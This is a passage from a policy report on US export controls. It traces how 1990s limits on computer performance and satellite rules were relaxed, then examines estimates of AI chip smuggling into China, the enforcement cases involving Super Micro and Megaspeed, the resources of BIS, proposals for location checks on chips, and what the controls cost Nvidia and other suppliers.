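The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Most new desktop computers sold in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 31 to 62 times the 1992 limit. If officials had kept that limit, they would have had to license nearly every exported computer. Even the 1995 civilian limit would have covered many ordinary desktops.

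The last increase shows how closely the government was following the market. The new limit was 190,000 MTOPS, the speed at which a popular server would run with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for almost four years and then rose 27-fold in two and a half years. Goodman and colleagues had already observed in 1995 that the government put off reviews until industry had built up a great deal of pressure. The government loosened the limit in large steps, when the rule had become absurd enough for companies to win the argument, whereas diffuse public support for a control may fade gradually.

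### When a computer can be controlled

Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit on computers makes sense only if important military work needs powerful computers, hostile countries can do that work, and governments can control the machines. They then looked for a range of limits that met all three conditions.

The bottom of the range is the most powerful computer that governments can't realistically control. To find it, they considered:

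- the computer's power, and whether a buyer can add to it later
- its physical size
- how many the manufacturers have made
- how many companies make it, and of what kind
- how many dealers and other channels sell it
- how quickly new products appear

A workstation sold through thousands of dealers is harder to track than a room-sized computer that the manufacturer's own engineers install for a few dozen customers. Goodman and colleagues also allowed for the time a new product takes to reach a mature market, which by then was no more than two years. The same computer could therefore be controllable at its launch and uncontrollable two years later.

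The top of the range is the computing power at which important military uses begin. They found that one group of uses, in research and weapons development, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000.

| | Uncontrollable up to (MTOPS) | Military uses still above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | Both groups |
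| Late 1996 or 1997 (forecast) | 7,500 | The group starting at 10,000 |
| Before 2000 (forecast) | More than 16,000 | Only uses that need still more power |

On these forecasts, the control would stop being effective at the lower end of both groups within five years. The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers was already below what Goodman and colleagues thought enforceable. They warned that trying to control such machines would damage the credibility of export controls and burden an important industry. GAO later summarised them as finding that control below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, called hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

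The computer case is the closest thing in the history of export controls to a test of market growth within a single regime. The same department administered the same kind of rule, and had to relax it as machines of a given power went from a handful of installations to being sold in shops. But the number of machines made was only one factor, and most of the others came with mass sales. Mass-market computers are small, made by many companies and sold through many dealers. If the market had grown tenfold while two firms still made and installed every machine, it might have stayed fairly easy to control.

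Faster chips also weakened the control. Because the rule set a fixed speed, they would have pushed ordinary computers past it even if nobody had bought more computers. A limit that rises with technology can still preserve a gap. The limit of 190,000 MTOPS was about 16 times the power of the fastest ordinary desktops of 2004. Such a limit is reasonable if the purpose is to keep rivals behind, but it doesn't help if a rival needs only the power of a 1995 supercomputer to design a particular weapon.

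### Clusters, inspections and Congress

Buyers could also link several permitted computers together. In 1999, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were doing this with less powerful American machines. The committee also judged, in the report's chapter *High Performance Computers*, that China had been using powerful computers for nuclear weapons work. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and that computing power alone can't simulate a nuclear explosion, which also requires data from real tests. China had carried out such tests, so the computers may have been useful to it.

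Some computers reached weapons laboratories without a licence. Russia obtained 16 IBM machines for Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, and agreed after two years of negotiations to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute, after a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence. It was returned to the United States that November. American officials could sometimes trace a large machine and get it moved, but they could not have done the same for thousands of desktops.

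Congress tried to slow the loosening. The defence act for the 1998 financial year required exporters to give notice before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and officials had to check on it after delivery. To raise that threshold, the president had to explain why to Congress and wait six months, which Congress later shortened to 60 days.

Officials fell behind on the checks, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700, including some on computers no longer advanced enough to need a licence. Chinese authorities had also refused access to some advanced machines. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls, but he kept them because the law required it. An attempt to repeal the law failed in the House in May 2003, by 217 votes to 207.

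The computer control formally remained in place, but the government allowed the sale of almost everything it had once covered. The 1992 limit held for only a few years, while the policy of keeping the most powerful machines from a few countries lasted much longer.

### Commercial satellites

The Cox committee began with allegations that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed technology to China while using Chinese rockets to launch their satellites. Congress responded to the allegations by moving commercial satellites and their parts onto the State Department's munitions list in March 1999. The rules for weapons then applied even to a television satellite for a customer in an allied country, and American engineers could need government approval just to discuss technical details with that customer.

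Lind and Mastanduno report that American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, and blame the export restrictions. Foreign manufacturers had a reason to stop using American parts, because a single controlled part could bring the whole satellite under American rules. The European company Thales Alenia Space offered satellites that it advertised as free of such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

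A fall of 22 percentage points is large, but the rules may not have caused all of it. Starting in 1998 inflates the American starting share, because American manufacturers were then building two large satellite-telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar. Both networks later went bankrupt, and demand for communications satellites slumped after the telecoms boom ended. European manufacturers might have gained ground anyway. The market is also so small that a few contracts can change the figures. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each order accounts for five percentage points. A fairer test would compare sales to American customers, who did not need export licences, with sales to foreign ones. If the rules caused the fall, most of the lost sales should be to foreign customers.

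The satellite makers eventually won looser controls. A law signed in January 2013 let the president move commercial satellites off the munitions list, and new rules in 2014 transferred most of them to the Commerce Department's more flexible system. The satellite makers had far fewer customers than the computer industry, but they were a few large companies with a clear grievance, and foreign rivals could offer a substitute for their products. The changes gave American companies easier access to allied customers, but Congress kept the ban on exports to China, the buyer that had prompted the rule.

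## Diversion estimates and enforcement records for AI chips

Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 89 percent of the computing capacity in the publicly known cases of AI chip smuggling from 2024 and 2025. US officials suspected the buyers in both cases long before they charged or blacklisted anyone, so the size of the lawful market did not hide these chips, though it may have hidden many others. The main estimates assume that the known cases are only part of the total, and the size of the rest is largely a guess.

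### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI estimated AI chip smuggling into China in two ways. It counted chips diverted from lawful channels outside China, and it separately estimated how many smuggled chips vendors were selling inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The first method starts with 12 alleged cases from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then made three adjustments:

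- It allowed for doubt within each case. For example, it assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed.
- It assumed that the reports overall were about 80 percent accurate.
- It assumed that investigators and reporters had detected about 25 percent of all smuggling.

A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. Allowing for the doubts about Super Micro and Megaspeed reduces 282,000 to about 190,000. Eighty percent of that is 152,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI instead drew each uncertain number at random many times and got a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

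The estimate depends far more on the detection rate than on the other assumptions. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 10 percent and 190,000 at 80 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than most illicit trade, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes their earlier shipments. That is plausible, but it may not apply to smugglers who set up a new shell company for each order.

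The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 vendors for that year and a wider range for 2025. It assumed a vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. At those rates, 75 vendors would sell between about 15,000 and 900,000 chips a year.

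Vendors vary in size, so Epoch AI sampled a separate volume for each, along with a shared factor that moves the whole market up or down. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such middlemen. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging their random draws, not their medians. This is why the combined median of 660,000 looks too high, given that the method with the lower median got more weight. Suppose two methods were each equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million. Each has a median of 500,000, but the nine possible averages have a median of 900,000, because a single draw of 1.6 million raises the average above 500,000.

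Averaging the two methods' estimates also narrows the range, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The narrower range is justified only if the methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods rely on some of the same press investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably a little wider than the published range.

### Other estimates of the same trade

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already made an estimate for 2024. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server makers or chipmakers, and send some of what they buy to China. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, projected the CNAS figure to 2025. The table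 gives medians and ranges as Epoch AI reports them.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

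The medians are fairly close, but this is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because Epoch AI based its resale method on CNAS's work and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's total. Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents are higher partly because it assumes smugglers handled newer chips.

The top of CNAS's range for 2024 is 45 times the bottom, compared with about 7 times for Epoch AI. Much of the difference arises because CNAS drew one average volume for all vendors, so a high draw raised every vendor's volume at once. Both ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling has gone undetected.

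CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

Some of the growth in smuggling in 2025 probably came from the US block on H20 sales to China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion in AI chips into China between April and July, while the block was in place. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted it, according to Epoch AI.

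Epoch AI's total also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Such rentals were generally lawful until November 2026, when a new rule restricted them, as MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The prosecutors allege that the servers went first to a company in Southeast Asia that could not have stored or used so many. They say most of the servers then went to China through brokers, though the indictment traces only $510 million worth, from April and May 2025.

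One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* notes that Super Micro is not a defendant. Its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and the third man, a sales manager, is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November, and press reports in early December said only that he denied the charges.

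The Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. That left about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports, unaccounted for. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026.

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium in a pipe, so measurement error can't plausibly explain such a gap. Some of the chips could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it complies with US export controls.

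The number could also be too low. The Information, a technology news site, reported that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips had gone to Chinese companies since 2023 through firms linked to a former Megaspeed executive. That figure is more than four times the value of the missing chips in Epoch AI's database, but it comes from unnamed sources close to the former executive.

### Whether a large market hid the chips

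Megaspeed was too large a buyer to escape notice, with known imports on the order of 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) recounts the later steps, citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. In the Super Micro case, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment.

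Much smaller orders can also attract attention. One broker's order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled, so an inspection alone may not stop diversion.

The known cases may overstate how concentrated smuggling is, because reporters and prosecutors are more likely to notice a billion-dollar scheme than a suitcase of chips. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 11 to 38 percent of the smuggled total, depending on how many of the alleged chips reached China. That leaves at least 400,000 H100-equivalents. If smugglers bought the rest in lots of 200 or 300 chips, they would have needed more than a thousand orders, which would have been much harder to pick out among lawful ones.

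But small sales inside China don't prove that smugglers bought in small lots, because one large diversion could supply dozens of vendors. Epoch AI says it is unclear how much of the vendors' stock came that way. The biggest known schemes were discovered despite the large market, but this evidence can't establish whether the market hid most of the smuggling.

### BIS's money and staff

BIS had a budget of $191 million in mid-2025, according to CNAS. That is about 4 cents for every $100 of Nvidia's data-centre sales at their late-2026 rate, and BIS also polices exports of all other dual-use goods. CNAS put the enforcement part at about $55 million. Enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even though BIS took on major new work in 2022, when the United States tightened controls on Russia and introduced the chip rules. By comparison, CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in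 profit on three reported cases.

BIS lost experts and other staff in 2025, some through buyouts and resignations, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). A spokesperson said the bureau was pursuing "strong rules and aggressive enforcement".

The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for the 2026 financial year, which would still have been only about 7 cents per $100 of Nvidia's sales. This comparison overstates the difficulty of enforcement, because BIS doesn't need to monitor every sale to a well-known American cloud company. Better enforcement could also pay for itself, since CNAS thinks that several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million.

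The first conviction in an AI chip diversion case came in November 2025, three years after the controls began. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million worth of chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors described the company as a shell with almost no assets, funded by more than $50 million from companies and people with ties to China. BIS needs staff to find companies like this because, on paper, they look much like other small traders.

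Prosecutions have since increased. In their joint statement of November 2026, the two departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. They also claimed that Commerce's monetary penalties had increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all export control cases, and one or two large settlements could produce such a rise, so it is weak evidence about penalties for smuggling AI chips.

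### Claims that officials blocked cases

Current and former officials have described to reporters an enforcement problem that more money would not solve. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported the claims of four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm. They said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had regularly obstructed investigations of foreign companies suspected of selling chips to China. One source said that officials cut back 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Investigators began sending cases to the FBI instead. Lutnick's spokesman called the allegations of interference "completely false".

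The departments' joint statement presents the Megaspeed case as a normal progression, in which Commerce investigated first and the Justice Department then led the criminal inquiry. A *New York Times* excerpt, published as Drudge Retort's *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*, reports instead that Commerce's work stopped suddenly in late 2025, after Nvidia's top lawyer emailed the investigators to ask about the inquiry and said Kessler had given him permission. The Times adds that agents sometimes talk to companies about cases that involve them, and that the reason for the email is unclear.

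The officials who spoke to CBS News were anonymous, and some of their details are unreliable. Commerce went about 13 months without adding a company to the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, but sources told CBS News it was 18 months. Commerce had last added companies on 9 October 2025, according to CBS News' earlier report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The gap was still the first of a year or more since 2008.

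The Entity List is the best evidence for telling a lack of means from a lack of will, because listing a known company costs little. Commerce added Megaspeed on 23 November 2026 (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026), 17 months after Nvidia had put the company on its own no-sell list. Commerce acted about two weeks after news broke of a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a former Megaspeed executive. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said his department and three other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, according to Infobae's *Secretario de Comercio interfirió en pesquisa sobre desvío de chips de Nvidia* (2026).

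Officials sometimes have good reasons to delay a listing. Megaspeed already knew about the investigation because agents had interviewed its chief executive, so a listing would not have alerted it. BIS justified the listing by a significant risk of diversion, which is easier to show than a crime, so evidence too weak for criminal charges might still have been enough.

Chris McGuire, who formerly worked on export controls at the National Security Council, says BIS's listing of Megaspeed left out a provision covering chips made outside the United States. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his view that Megaspeed could therefore still obtain them unless another rule stopped it.

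The delay in listing Megaspeed seems to reflect unwillingness more than a lack of resources, although finding hundreds of small shell companies probably does require more staff. If the officials' accounts are right, the size of the chip market weakened enforcement mainly by giving Nvidia, the dominant seller, influence over officials. But Nvidia's sales may not fully explain that influence, since Huang is also a close ally of President Trump.

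### Policing a market with few producers

Five companies design most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. BIS can therefore learn a lot from one company's records, as when it asked Nvidia about direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A dominant seller can also cut off a suspicious customer without waiting for the government.

This only works if the companies look for problems. Huang told senators in December that smuggling happens further down the supply chain, among "the customers of our customers" or buyers beyond them. That may be true of many cases, but reporters have named Nvidia as one of Megaspeed's direct suppliers. Having one main manufacturer doesn't guarantee control either. In 2025 US officials were investigating TSMC over its role in making chips for Huawei.

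CNAS suggests requiring companies to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner. Officials could then use serial numbers to trace each chip to its last recorded owner and ask that owner to produce it. CNAS also wants rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American programme for financial fraud that has helped to collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. A large smuggling scheme needs salespeople, drivers and warehouse staff, any of whom might report it, so relying on whistleblowers doesn't become much harder as the lawful market grows.

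The bulk of AI servers should also help enforcement. Companies usually install the most powerful chips in servers that hold eight. If each server weighs 100 kilograms, the servers for Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips would weigh more than 600 tonnes. Smugglers can't carry that across a border in luggage, but they have got servers past customs by mislabelling shipments. Bulk is more useful to inspectors at a data centre, who can see whether the expected racks are there.

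### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Guangzhou, China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip would take about 17 milliseconds, so a faster connection can't make a chip in Guangzhou pass this test.

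The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, The Standard reports. A House committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In early December, Congress still had to pass it as part of the annual defence bill.

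The Chip Security Act's requirement to verify chips' location has become more flexible since sponsors introduced the bill in the US Congress in May 2025. The first version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the requirement. A later version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also lists periodic audits at the customer's site and certificates from American companies that all their chips are accounted for. The committee's 2026 version gives Commerce a year.

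Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose periodic inspections, which would give smugglers time to prepare unless the inspections were unannounced. Commerce would also have to act on what the checks found, and in the Megaspeed case it took more than a year to blacklist a company it was already investigating.

Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Even if these are mostly recent models, they amount to only about 1 percent of the computing capacity that companies had bought by the end of 2025. Nvidia hasn't said what happens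 to a customer who refuses to use the tool.

One objection to such checks is their cost. The location servers are cheap to run, but explaining missing replies would take more work. If 0.1 percent of ten million chips failed to reply in a month, investigators would have 10,000 cases to explain. One power cut might account for thousands of them, so it would make sense to investigate whole data centres instead of individual chips. BIS would still need staff or trusted auditors to do this.

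Security is a harder objection to answer. Anyone who stole a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. Foreign customers may also worry that American tracking software could let someone spy on their work or shut down their chips. A location check needs neither ability, since the chip only signs a message and sends it back. But unless independent experts could examine the software, customers would have to trust the manufacturer that it does nothing more.

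Location records could also reveal how much computing capacity a company has and where. A timing check can limit this by recording only that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of a server. The audits that the act allows as an alternative would reveal more, because inspectors would have to visit the building and count the chips.

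## Cost and licensing records: who pays for AI chip controls and who contests them

Many American suppliers have lost customers they couldn't replace because of export controls. Nvidia has lost much less, because buyers outside China have wanted more chips than it could make. Nvidia still fought the rules, and since 2022 the US government has tightened them five times and loosened them four times. From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, more than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived, largely because the Chinese government held up imports.

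### What American suppliers lost

BIS usually refuses licences to American firms that want to supply a Chinese company on its Entity List. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, measured what such listings cost the suppliers. They compared American suppliers of newly listed companies with firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers, from three years before each listing to three years after. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the study. Two of the four researchers work for the Federal Reserve and two for the University of Massachusetts, so none depends on a chip company.

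In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent after adjusting for wider market movements. This was a one-time loss of market value, averaging $857 million per supplier and totaling about $130 billion for all 156. The suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, compared with similar firms. Banks lent them less in term loans, charged them more and gave them less time to repay. Their capital spending didn't fall significantly.

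The suppliers also gave up lawful business, ending 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods to listed companies. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers found no significant number of replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. Some of the cost reached ordinary savers. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, reports lower returns and greater volatility at mutual funds that held the suppliers' shares.

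These results don't transfer directly to AI chips. The share-price data end in 2022, before the AI boom, and listing a named company is different from barring every chip above a certain speed. The results show what a control costs when a supplier has spare goods and no other buyer for them.

### What Nvidia lost in China and gained elsewhere

Nvidia's clearest losses came when the US government changed a rule after the company had made the chips. The H20 restriction of April 2025 led to a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. Nvidia also could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and it estimated its lost orders for the next quarter at about $8 billion. These lost sales would have been about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue over the two quarters. Adding the charge to them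 would count the cost of the chips twice. Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia later took a much smaller charge of $0.4 billion for the H200.

Yet Nvidia's revenue rose from $18.1 billion in the quarter to October 2023 to $35.1 billion in the same quarter a year later (Nvidia, 2024). Revenue for that quarter reached $57 billion in 2025 and $115.8 billion in 2026. Licensed sales of its Hopper chips to China made up only $2.4 billion, or about 2 percent, of the 2026 figure, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

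Billing records are a poor guide to where the chips went. In the quarter to July 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue, compared with $2.8 billion for those billed in China. But Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia almost always shipped the Singapore orders elsewhere, and that 99 percent of the revenue from controlled data-centre products billed there came from US-based customers.

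In May 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, warned that losing a Chinese market of nearly $50 billion "would have a material adverse impact". That sum was about 28 percent of Nvidia's yearly revenue at the time, but only about 11 percent at its late-2026 rate. By December 2026 Kress was interim chief executive and sounded much less worried. A new rule had restricted cloud companies from renting large amounts of computing capacity to Chinese customers, but she said most of these companies had told Nvidia that other customers wanted the capacity. UDN's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡* reports that Nvidia took the rule into account and still raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70 percent to 75 percent.

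Kress's warning and her reassurance may both have been true, even though the warning helped Nvidia's lobbying and the reassurance helped its share price. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and had trouble selling it elsewhere, but almost any cloud company would buy its newest chips.

Investment banks expected the new rule to hurt more. Jefferies thought it might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would be 6 to 8 percent of Nvidia's total revenue next year, which will be about $740 billion if the company meets its own forecasts. *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* reports that a UBS analyst estimated export controls put up to 10 percent of revenue at risk. Nvidia's shares fell 4.1 percent on the day BIS announced the rule, but *KI-Chips* notes that an index of chip companies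 fell 5.3 percent. Investors apparently did not think Nvidia was unusually exposed.

In 2021, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that losing all Chinese customers would cost the American chip industry between $54 billion and $124 billion in output. Nvidia alone now takes in $115.8 billion in three months. That makes the total look much less alarming than it did in 2021, though it doesn't help an American toolmaker that has lost its Chinese customers.

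A large permitted market makes a control easier for the seller to bear, as long as the seller can't make enough chips to meet demand. Nvidia can then sell the chips it can't sell in China to other buyers. If Nvidia could make more chips than the rest of the world wanted, each blocked sale would cost it money, however large its total revenue.

### The arguments behind each rule

The table lists the main changes to the US rules on AI chips.

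| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to send advanced AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Rule extended to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to meet the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework: licensing worldwide, with caps for many countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces the end of the Diffusion Framework | Looser |
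| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows H200 sales for a 25 percent fee | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200s and similar chips replaces a presumption of denial | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

The Biden administration originally defended the controls on military grounds, telling Nvidia in 2022 that the licence requirement would address the risk of "military end use" in China, according to a company filing quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. Nvidia then designed the H800 chip to stay within the limits. In October 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, argued that the rules had to prevent such workarounds, and BIS restricted the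 H800 too. Nvidia replaced it with the H20.

Supporters of the Diffusion Framework wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, and to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and among its closest allies. But the rule would have restricted buyers in most of the world. BIS said in May 2025 that it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with friendly governments. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, praised the rule's withdrawal, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*. Mint reports that, according to the Commerce Department, the rule was never enforced. It put far more of its burden on lawful buyers than any of the other rules, so its failure supports the claim that a large lawful market weakens a control. However, a new president had just taken office, and he might have dropped his predecessor's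 rule anyway.

When the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and other officials argued that Chinese companies might already be able to get chips as good or better. Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين* reports that some officials privately objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replied that the H20 was far better than anything Huawei could make. He also cited reports that Tencent had trained a model on H20s, probably using enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules.

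The dispute was about the quantity of chips as well as their quality. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, Moolenaar argued that Huawei's manufacturer would make only about 200,000 of one leading chip in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. A few good Chinese chips would not have replaced hundreds of thousands of H20s. Moolenaar proposed a limit that would stay just ahead of the best chip China could make in volume, and so would rise over time like the computer limits of the 1990s. But a limit on speed alone wouldn't restrict how many chips China bought.

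The government also began to charge for permission to sell chips to China, and this income gives it a reason to keep approving sales. In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). He set the H200 fee at 25 percent. If that fee applied to the full price of the Hopper chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026, it would have raised $600 million, about three times BIS's yearly budget.

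### The H200 decision and its conditions

Trump argued that selling H200s to China would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that the H200 is roughly six times as powerful.

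Members of both parties opposed the sales. Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, said the sales conflicted with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which makes it US policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They pointed out that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications". Days before Trump's decision, six senators from both parties had introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have blocked licences for at least 30 months for any chips more powerful than those already permitted. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said he didn't consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on whether to sell chips to China.

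BIS wrote Trump's decision into a formal rule in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
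- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips had to pass through the United States, where they faced a 25 percent tariff.

Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that sales under these conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Under the condition on quantity, China's allowance would grow with lawful American demand. If American customers bought two million chips, China could buy one million. This protected American buyers, but it set no fixed limit on the number of chips in China.

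### Chips approved and chips delivered

The licensing figures became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to release them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that 879,868 chips were approved between December 2025 and May 2026. That is 26 percent of those requested, though some of the other requests may still have been pending.

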